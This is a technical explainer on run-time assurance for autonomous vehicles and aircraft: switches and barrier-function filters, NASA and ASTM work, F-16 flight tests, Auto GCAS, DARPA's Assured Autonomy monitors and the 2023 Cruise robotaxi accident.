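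Few vehicles have a safe set as simple as the car's. For an aircraft, which can turn, climb and roll, engineers often can't write a formula for the boundary of this set. Instead, they can have the program simulate the trusted controller's manoeuvre from the next state. If the simulated vehicle breaks no limit and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill or a level circle, the next state is in the safe set. This takes more computing time during operation, and errors in the model of the vehicle's motion build up over a long simulation.

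Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. If the switch does this as soon as the vehicle is safe again, the untrusted controller may immediately repeat its mistake, and control may switch rapidly between it and the trusted controller. Many designs therefore keep the trusted controller in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition.

### Changing the command as little as possible

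A switch that allows everything until the last moment and then brakes fully is uncomfortable, and it gives up whatever the untrusted controller was trying to do. A filter corrects the command gradually. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands u that the vehicle can carry out, subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the untrusted controller's command and u is the command the filter sends on. The condition after "subject to" is a barrier constraint, and h is called a control barrier function. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the constraint limits how quickly the vehicle can use up its safety margin. It lets h fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the boundary but prevents any decrease at the boundary, so the vehicle can't cross it.

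For the car, u is the acceleration, with negative values for braking. The margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b)

With the simple choice α(h) = γh, the constraint becomes

u ≤ −b + bγh/v

Full braking (u = −b) satisfies this whenever h ≥ 0, so the filter always has a solution inside the safe set.

Suppose γ is 1 per second, and the untrusted controller again holds the car at 20 metres a second, so u_des = 0. The filter leaves that command unchanged until h falls below 20 metres, which happens when the car is 45 metres from the wall, compared with 26 for the switch. One second later, the car is 26 metres from the wall and braking at about 4.6 metres a second squared. Braking peaks at about 6.5, below the limit of 8, and the car slows to a crawl less than half a metre from the wall.

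A larger γ makes the filter act later and more abruptly. With γ = 2, it would start at 35 metres. A smaller γ gives a smoother ride, but the filter begins to restrict the untrusted controller while the car could still stop easily.

### What NASA proved

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the switching design correct for uncrewed aircraft. The researchers, at NASA's Langley Research Center, used PVS, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They showed that a safety property S always holds if three conditions are met:

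- At the start, S is true. Either the condition M, which allows the untrusted controller to run, is also true, or a handover condition G is.
- While the untrusted controller runs between checks, S stays true, and whenever M becomes false, G is true.
- From any state where G is true, the trusted controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

In the wall example, S means that the car hasn't hit the wall, M means that it is more than 26 metres away, and G means that its margin is zero or more. If the car can't exceed 20 metres a second and the program checks every 0.05 seconds, the three conditions hold. The untrusted controller can move the car at most one metre closer to the wall before the next check, which leaves enough room to stop.

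The proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box, so it applies equally to a neural network, conventional software or a person. It also allows for a delay of up to τ between checks. In one example, a drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. Working through the proof showed that τ had to be below a certain limit, which gave the engineers a requirement for the sensors.

The switching condition printed for this example appears to be wrong, because it requires a smaller gap when checks are less frequent. With a speed difference of 10 metres a second, braking of 5 metres a second squared and one second between checks, the following drone could close the gap by 10 metres before the next check and by another 10 while braking. The printed formula allows only 7.5 metres for both, on top of the minimum gap. It seems to count the delay as braking time, perhaps because of an error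 in copying the formula from the proof. The general rule isn't affected, but a drone that used the printed formula would be unsafe.

A proof of this kind also depends on correct values for the vehicle's position, speed and braking limit. If any of these is wrong, the three conditions may hold in the computer's calculations but not on the runway.

### What the standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the design into requirements for aircraft makers. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and it wrote the document mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The untrusted controller, which the standard calls the complex function, can be any software or hardware that hasn't gone through the usual aviation checks. Four trusted parts surround it:

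| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only data that the other trusted parts may use |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft or the complex function is approaching a limit |
| Switch | Selects one source of commands |
| Recovery function | Provides commands that keep the aircraft safe |

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that the trusted parts must meet the assurance level the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an error by the complex function could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the recovery function must meet the strictest level.

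The aircraft may operate only where at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can deal with it. In its standard, ASTM calls this region the system's coverage. For example, a recovery function that lands a drone safely in an open field provides no coverage over a lake. ASTM also warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

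The most important requirement for a perception network is that the safety monitor and the recovery function may use only "assured" data, meaning data backed by enough evidence to be trusted. The output of an ordinary perception network doesn't qualify, so before the monitor can use it, the input manager has to check that it is in a plausible range and consistent with other measurements, possibly by having several sensors vote.

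### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

In September 2024, researchers tested a similar filter on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to try out new control software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights with 14 test points. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

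The untrusted controller was a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. The trusted manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly simulated this turn from the aircraft's current state and set h to the smallest margin along the way.

Solving the full optimisation would have required calculating how h changes with every part of the aircraft's state, which takes too much computing for a model of this size. Singletary and colleagues blended the two commands instead:

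u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_turn, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

At the boundary, h is zero and λ is 1, so the software has full control. When βh is 0.7, control is split about equally, and when βh is 3, the pilot has 95 percent of it. The constant β sets how close to the boundary the software starts to take over.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
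| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within both limits but bobbed up and down near them |
| A line on the map (a geofence) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the line and didn't cross it |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, crossing neither |
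| Geofence, altitude floor and g-limits | Tried repeatedly to break them, in one test for 10 minutes | The aircraft respected the geofence and floor, with slight overshoots in g |

The overshoots show that a guarantee depends on the model behind it. The software treated the aircraft as a point and assumed its load would approach the commanded value smoothly. The real aircraft's response was more complicated and briefly exceeded the limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The bobbing occurred because the designers chose to leave the pilot some control near the limits, so the pilot and the software kept working against each other.

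A pilot who deliberately tries to break the rules is a reasonable substitute for a network that issues bad commands, because the filter treats both as sources of commands. But the tests did not cover perception. The aircraft's own systems supplied its position, altitude and load, and the geofence was a fixed line.

### Ground collision avoidance in service

The best evidence that run-time assurance can work without a diagnosis comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Without needing to detect that the pilot was unconscious, Auto GCAS rolled the wings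 level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground. Because the manoeuvre is always the same, engineers could test it thoroughly in advance, and pilots recognise it from their own training.

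Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

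The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. That count is old, and its latest confirmed save dates from July 2020. In 2001, before the system was in service, a test pilot and a photographer died when their jet flew into the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the commander of the squadron that later tested the system said it could have saved them.

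Other air forces are still adopting it. Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, and testing of new flight software began in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported in December 2026 that Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system of this kind on its F-16s.

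Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a self-driving car does because it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. Hills don't move, so engineers can map them in advance, and the aircraft's navigation system measures its position and speed. Engineers have also applied run-time assurance to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, including in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program.

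### When the distance is wrong

The switch and the filter both calculate the car's margin from a measured distance. Suppose the wall example is unchanged except that this measurement comes from a perception network and is 11 metres too long, about the size of the error in Cai and Koutsoukos's heavy-rain test.

The switch acts when the reading falls to 26 metres, but the car is then only 15 metres from the wall. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at

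√(20² − 2 × 8 × 15) ≈ 12.6 metres a second, or 46 km/h

| Design | Starts braking, correct reading | Result | Starts braking, reading 11 m too long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 26 m from the wall | Stops about 1 m short | 15 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 46 km/h |
| Filter | 45 m from the wall | Slows to a crawl within 0.5 m | 34 m from the wall | Hits the wall at about 42 km/h |

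Both designs still help, since the car would otherwise have hit the wall at 72 km/h. But neither detects a problem. At impact, the calculated margin is still positive, at 1 metre for the switch and about 2.6 metres for the filter. A recording of the monitor's calculations would show the car inside the safe set throughout.

The override may not act at all if the untrusted controller uses the same wrong reading as the monitor. For example, the controller might brake at a steady 5 metres per second squared and plan to stop 2 metres from the wall. Every command is safe according to that reading, so the monitor lets them all through, and the real car hits the wall at 34 km/h.

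An obvious remedy is to subtract 11 metres from every reading as a buffer, so that the car stops in time even when the reading is 11 metres too long. Hobbs and colleagues describe more general versions, which keep the vehicle safe for every disturbance within a stated range. But with the 11-metre buffer, a car whose reading is correct starts braking at 37 metres and stops about 12 metres short of the obstacle. It can't park or queue in traffic, because it can never get closer than 11 metres to an obstacle.

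The buffer also works only if engineers know the largest possible error. They can usually get this figure for a radar altimeter or a wheel-speed sensor from its specification and tests. For a perception network, they can measure the largest error on the test images, but an unfamiliar image may produce a larger one.

The checks in the ASTM standard may not catch the error either. A reading of 37 metres instead of 26 is plausible. If the error stays at 11 metres, the reading also falls by one metre every 0.05 seconds as the car approaches, which matches the speedometer. The input manager needs a separate distance measurement, for example from radar or lidar, to expose the error.

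This is easier than it sounds because the trusted program needs much less information than the controller. A driving network may have to recognise lanes, signs and pedestrians, while the monitor in the wall example needs only the distance to the nearest thing ahead. It doesn't matter how opaque the network is as long as a simple, well-tested sensor can supply that distance. If only the network can supply it, the trusted program depends on the component it is supposed to guard against.

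Even Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation data were wrong. Separate monitors therefore check the supporting systems for failures, and Auto GCAS must not act while one is present. These monitors can detect a missing signal or an impossible value fairly easily, but a believable, wrong distance from a camera is much harder to detect. Run-time assurance that relies on a camera still requires a way to detect perception failures, a problem it seemed to avoid.

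For a weapon, the state that matters may be the target's identity. A rule that blocked any launch against a friendly aircraft would not have stopped the Patriot battery from shooting down the Tornado, because the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile.

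## What DARPA's Assured Autonomy program built and tested

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, was an attempt to combine monitors and overrides and test them on real vehicles. According to the announcement, which I-Connect007 reposted, operators must be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably so that someone can act if it isn't.

Testing alone could not provide that confidence. In *Assured Autonomy*, a 2017 briefing, program manager Neema cites a RAND estimate that testing a self-driving car thoroughly enough would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

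### A safety argument that changes during operation

Engineers who build aircraft and other dangerous systems often write an assurance case, a structured argument linking a safety claim to evidence. The claim might be that a taxiing aircraft will stay on the runway, and the evidence might be test runs and a proof about the steering software. Engineers normally finish this argument before the system enters service.

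Evidence from testing a neural network may hold only in conditions like those of the tests. Neema calls this conditional evidence. For example, a network might keep an aircraft on the runway in 1,000 simulated runs, all in the morning. If a monitor then detects images unlike the morning ones, those runs no longer support the claim that the network will keep the aircraft on the runway, and confidence in that claim should fall while the aircraft is still moving.

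In the process that DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls continual assurance, engineers provisionally establish at design time that the system is safe and works correctly, and monitors keep checking and updating that judgment during operation.

Neema planned three phases, one of 18 months and two of 15, running from spring 2018 to spring 2022. The briefing gives illustrative targets for each:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
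|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-enabled components in the system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing needed for monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, compared with 10,000–100,000 before | One-tenth | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

### Three vehicles

| Vehicle | Who ran the tests | Research teams | Task |
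|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow the runway centreline and avoid obstacles |
| Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Autonomous undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seabed without a map |

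Other teams worked on the design tools. Galois' *Assured Learning*, for example, outlines a way to train networks so that engineers can prove them correct.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations on all three vehicles that ended the first phase. In the live aircraft exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the testers blocked the camera feed or added noise to it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

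HRL's software on the Army vehicle sorted lidar measurements into ground and obstacles. HRL had proved safety properties using a mathematical model of the system. Its monitor checked the assumptions behind those proofs by measuring how far the real system departed from the model.

DARPA doesn't report how many trials it ran or how often the monitors raised false alarms or missed failures on any of the vehicles. In the same announcement, Neema said important work remained before the technologies would be ready to deploy.

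### Taxiing with four monitors

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the Collins system on Boeing's taxiing aircraft in the most detail. As in the earlier taxiing examples, the aircraft steers using a neural network that processes camera images.

Aviation rules require evidence that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers can trace ordinary code to those requirements, but not a neural network's weights. Collins therefore accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and added monitors to limit the consequences.

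| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity readings to estimate the distance from the centreline | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or has a larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements | When the other two position monitors are unavailable |
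| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the network's training data | To allow recovery from a temporary slowdown or stop |

The first three monitors estimate position without using the network, but the errors of two of them grow with time. If the GPS velocity is wrong by a steady 0.1 metres a second, the estimated position is off by 1 metre after 10 seconds and 2 metres after 20. The inertial monitor's errors grow faster because it adds up its acceleration measurements twice to get position. A steady error of 0.02 metres a second squared also puts the position off by 1 metre after 10 seconds, but by 4 metres after 20.

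To limit this growth, the system resets the GPS position from the vision estimate and starts the inertial estimate from the better of the other two. A mistake in the vision estimate can therefore carry over into the others.

A program called the monitor selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, uses that monitor's estimate to choose among three commands: normal, slow and halt. It accounts for both the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped.

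Suppose the runway's edge is 15 metres from the centreline and the best estimate puts the aircraft 9 metres out, give or take 3 metres. The aircraft could be as far as 12 metres out, which is still on the runway. But if it would drift another 4 metres while stopping, it could end up 16 metres out, so the contingency manager has to act.

The slow command is meant to prevent needless stops. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. If the problem was brief, the aircraft can speed up again without having stopped on the runway.

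The aircraft uses a network to follow the painted line because a GPS estimate that may be 3 metres off is too rough for that task. The same estimate is accurate enough to show that a runway edge 15 metres away isn't close. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. On a runway they largely can, because the edges don't move and their positions are in a database.

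### What Collins proved and what it demonstrated

The team, which also included Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications. The engineers described mathematically what each program had to do, and tools produced the code and a proof that it met the specification.

The team also used a tool called AGREE. Engineers state the assumptions about each part's inputs and the guarantees about its outputs, and AGREE checks whether these together imply the safety requirement for the whole system.

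Like NASA's proof of the switching design, this proof depends on accurate position estimates. If the GPS monitor understates its error, a correct selector may still choose a bad estimate, and the contingency manager will then apply its rules correctly to the wrong position.

For the demonstration, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. These defects are realistic, because engineers had traced failures of a taxiing network to afternoon shadows.

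Cofer shows the morning-trained network first without the monitors and then with them. In the second run, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They also intervened when the aircraft used the afternoon-trained network, and the contingency manager ordered the aircraft to slow or halt because of its predicted distance from the centreline.

The monitors did this without identifying shadows as the cause. But Cofer doesn't report how many runs the team made, how often the aircraft left the runway without monitoring, or how often it stopped unnecessarily. The slow command was a sensible way to reduce needless stops, but the demonstration doesn't show how well it worked. The scenarios also include defects in the network but none in the monitors.

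### Expressing trust as a probability

Another team on the Boeing project quantified its trust in the taxiing system. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline, a type of figure they call an assurance measure.

The network studied has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The assurance measure uses the network's estimates of position and heading without assuming they are correct.

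Asaadi and colleagues divide the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. A dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities over time, gives each strip a probability of containing the aircraft. It draws on four kinds of information:

- where the aircraft probably was a moment ago
- the network's earlier estimates, which affected the steering
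- the current image, which a separate set of 280 decision trees uses to estimate the position
- whether a detector considers the image unfamiliar

An unfamiliar image is weaker evidence of the aircraft's position, so the probability spreads over more strips, but the image doesn't trigger an alarm by itself.

The assurance measure is the total for the seven central strips:

P(within 2 metres) = P(strip 2) + P(strip 3) + … + P(strip 8)

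If the two outer strips have probabilities of 20 and 12 percent, the measure is 68 percent. The system rejects the claim of safe taxiing when the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30 percent, so the claim fails here, at 32 percent. Asaadi and colleagues set that threshold with their industrial partners, balancing the danger of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

The model also predicts about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. This period is based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2-metre limit. The system converts the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop, and a display shows it to the safety crew.

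Asaadi and colleagues tested the measure in a flight simulator with two versions of Boeing's network. One was trained on afternoon images in clear and overcast weather, and the other on clear-weather images. The table compares the taxiing system's own position estimates with the assurance measure. A "safe moment" is one when the aircraft was actually within 2 metres of the centreline, and any other moment is a "violation".

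| Network's training | Test conditions | Taxiing system: safe moments recognised | Taxiing system: violations recognised | Assurance measure: safe moments recognised | Assurance measure: violations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | Clear, 7.30 am | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Afternoon | Clear, 10.15 am | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Afternoon | Overcast, 7.30 am | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
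| Clear weather | Overcast, 12.15 pm | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11.45 am | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

In the overcast test at 12.15 pm, the network almost always placed the aircraft within the limit, even during 99 percent of the time it was outside. An operator who saw only the network's output would have had almost no sign of trouble. The assurance measure detected nearly all of these violations.

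The measure also rejected 20 percent of the safe moments. If the aircraft were outside the limit 5 percent of the time, about four in five alarms would be false. Asaadi and colleagues don't report how many stops this would cause. Successive moments on a runway are similar, so the false alarms could come in a few long stretches or many short ones.

The measure's good results probably owe a lot to the decision trees, which learned to estimate position from about 37,000 image samples with known positions. The trees are in effect a second perception system using the same camera. The test conditions were new to both systems but came from the same simulator as the training images. Asaadi and colleagues also did not show that the monitor's own software is reliable, leaving that to later work.

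The measure gives the crew a probability about something they understand, the aircraft's position on the runway. But if it falls from 95 to 60 percent, they can't tell from that alone whether the cause is a shadow, a worn centreline or a faulty camera.

### A collision-avoidance network in flight

In the second phase, Boeing and Collins moved from taxiing to avoiding other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network that plans a route around another aircraft and back to the original course.

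The network learned by trial and error in about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying. The simulated aircraft could turn at no more than 3 degrees a second, although the real one, a Cessna 208 Caravan, could turn at 5. This limit made the Caravan more likely to be able to follow the planned routes. The network produces a route of 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds.

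In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its course 98 percent of the time. Osipychev and colleagues report that most failures began with the two aircraft so close that a conflict was probably unavoidable, but they still consider the failure rate too high for the network to operate without a safety layer.

Collins supplied that layer, which Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sets out. When the system receives a warning of a possible conflict, it works as follows:

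1. The network and a separate backup planner each propose a route.
2. The monitor predicts the path of the other aircraft.
3. It predicts the path of its own aircraft under each proposal and checks whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart.
4. A selector chooses one of the routes and sends it to the autopilot.

Unlike the basic Simplex switch, this monitor can reject a bad plan before the aircraft starts to follow it. But the backup can't help if the warning comes too late for any route to be safe.

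Boeing demonstrated the avoidance network on the Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021, according to Osipychev and colleagues. Cofer and colleagues presented their flight test with run-time assurance at a conference in 2022. The test used two aircraft, one acting as the intruder.

Cofer's later slides show four kinds of case: ordinary encounters from different directions, a moving area of bad weather, a deliberately defective network, and a request for a new plan so that the monitor could check further ahead. The test shows that the parts could work together in flight, but Cofer doesn't give the figures needed to judge how reliable the monitor is, which are the number of encounters, the distances between the aircraft and how often the selector chose the backup.

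Engineers from Collins and Boeing also analysed one of the avoidance networks with Marabou, a program that searches a whole range of inputs for cases that break a rule. They confirmed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found cases in which it failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. The network violated their expectations in five of the six types of encounter they examined. A 98 percent success rate in random encounters had not revealed how many of these weaknesses there were. This is a good argument for having the monitor.

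The flight test provides only limited evidence about perception failures because the avoidance network is not a perception network. The other aircraft's position came from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. Osipychev and colleagues assume that the network receives exact information and that the other aircraft doesn't change course.

Cofer expects small networks with a few numerical inputs to be the first to meet the strictest aviation requirements. Engineers may be able to show that no unintended behaviour remains in these networks. Vision networks are still too large and complex for this, so they most need runtime monitoring.

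### Following a pipe under water

Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle depended on perception. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes Vanderbilt's design, in which one network extracts information about a pipe on the seabed from sonar images. A second network uses that information and the position of any obstacle to choose a speed and heading.

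The assurance monitor applies the conformal method from the braking test to sonar data. Karsai and colleagues illustrate it with a run in which the vehicle loses sight of the pipe.

This case suits a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to follow a pipe can't give a useful answer when there is no pipe in the image, so the images that are unfamiliar are likely to be the ones it gets wrong. The vehicle also moves slowly and may have time to search for the pipe. In Perrow's terms, it is less tightly coupled than a car in traffic, although poor communication under water makes it harder for a person to help.

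Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* sets a goal of very few missed failures and few false alarms. Karsai and colleagues report that their monitors met a similar standard, but the evidence they present comes from the driving simulator. They give no error rates for the undersea monitor.

They also found that a monitor takes about as long to run as the network it checks. This may conflict with Neema's target of 10 percent extra computing, depending on how much computing the rest of the vehicle needs.

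DARPA reported that the undersea vehicle used much less time and energy than before and could combine several missions into one. This is evidence that the networks were useful, but it doesn't show whether the monitor detected their failures.

Karsai and colleagues also calculated every position the vehicle could reach in one control step and showed that none touched the obstacle. Such a calculation covers every input within a stated range, which testing can't do, but it is limited to one step and depends on correct information about the obstacle.

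They later ran a similar calculation on a one-tenth-scale model car as it drove. A network steered the car from camera images at 1 metre a second. A monitor calculated the positions the car could reach and, if any overlapped an obstacle, switched to a simpler controller that drove at 0.7 metres a second. The car hit obstacles without the monitor and avoided them with it. In timing tests of 20 runs for each of two kinds of controller, each check added about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average. Karsai and colleagues don't report how many collisions the monitor prevented.

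### What became of the program

DARPA doesn't appear to have published a final report comparing the program's results with its original targets. The final demonstration was scheduled for 2022, but at least some work continued after that. HigherGov's record of HRL's contract, *FA875018C0092*, shows that the end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024 and the potential value rose from about $10 million to $12.6 million. The contract is now listed as complete.

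The program's clearest product is a collection of software tools, many of them for designing and testing systems with neural networks. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* records their release through CPS-VO, an online research community, and a planned release through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was then the Pentagon's AI office. No public record seems to show whether the planned release happened or whether a military service adopted the tools.

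According to Cofer, Collins's project in another DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, continues the work on runtime monitoring and changing assurance cases. The project combines neural networks with explicit rules, and its intended uses include autonomous surveillance and reconnaissance.

DARPA sometimes announces when a military service takes over its technology. In March 2026, it announced that it had transferred an autonomous flight system from another program, ALIAS, to the US Army on an experimental Black Hawk helicopter (DARPA, 2026). There appears to be no similar announcement for Assured Autonomy, and no public evidence that any fielded weapon uses the program's monitors. Such a weapon could still exist, because armed forces don't usually publish details of their weapons' software.

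## After the alarm: fallback actions and the operator

Boeing's taxiing aircraft could respond to almost any alarm by slowing down or stopping, because a stationary aircraft on an empty runway endangers nobody. In other settings, the fallback action can itself be dangerous.

### When stopping is safe

A car in traffic has no fallback action that is always safe. Stopping in lane can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance, and pulling over means driving further with equipment that may be faulty. Engineers call the goal of a fallback action a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, this only means the car has come to a stable stop. Another action might have carried less risk.

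Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had its cars choose among several fallback actions according to how much driving ability they had left. The scheme appears in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator after a serious accident.

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
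| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in lane |

To choose a row, the car needs at least a rough diagnosis.

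For a weapon, the usual equivalent of stopping is holding fire, and the risk of doing so depends on what the weapon is for. A drone looking for a vehicle to attack can usually let a doubtful target go, but a battery defending a base can't, because if the incoming missile is real, holding fire lets it through.

A rough calculation shows how the same alarm can call for opposite actions. Let q be the probability that a target is hostile, H the expected number of deaths if the crew hold fire and it is hostile, and F the number if they shoot and it is friendly. If the shot always destroys its target, firing costs fewer lives on average when

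q > F / (F + H)

Suppose a crew think a track is 90 percent likely to be a missile. Their monitor then raises an alarm, which it does for 50 percent of wrong classifications and 10 percent of right ones. The odds that the track is a missile fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 5, so q is now 64 percent. If the missile would kill ten people and a friendly aircraft carries two, the threshold is 2/12, or 17 percent, and the crew should still fire. For an attack drone, letting a real target go might lead to 0.5 deaths on average. The threshold is then 2/2.5, or 80 percent, and the drone should hold fire.

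To change the defending crew's decision, the alarm would have to be at least 45 times as likely to sound for a wrong classification as for a right one. None of the monitors described so far comes close to that on realistic images. A weaker alarm could still help if it led the crew to make another check, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute.

### A harmful fallback after a wrong diagnosis

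On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had stopped in its lane, and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then moved off again with her underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the investigation report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data for it. Koopman later merged the report's separate timelines. The main events were:

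| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The robotaxi's software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its collision detector registers a side impact |
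| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

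After a collision, the software based its response partly on the type of object and partly on where the object had struck the car. It treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so failing to recognise the pedestrian made no difference at this stage. The harmful mistake was that the detector placed her at the side of the car. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors feeding it had only her raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane.

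The car classified the collision as a side impact, which counted as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, and the software did not accept the position. The car would have stayed still if it had located the impact correctly, and probably also if the map had been correct.

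Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand, so monitoring the equipment for malfunctions could not have prevented it. A camera on the left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

The car had moved because of a specific but wrong diagnosis, and a much cruder check ended the dragging. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The car treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped, without ever detecting the person underneath. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

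The remote staff in Arizona could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and suggests that its designers may have been reacting to criticism of stalled robotaxis that blocked traffic. People also took a long time to piece the facts together. Cruise first rated the accident as minor. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that evening, but the company's crisis team did not get a clear account of the dragging until 3.45 the next morning, more than six hours after the accident.

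Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

### When hundreds of cars ask for help

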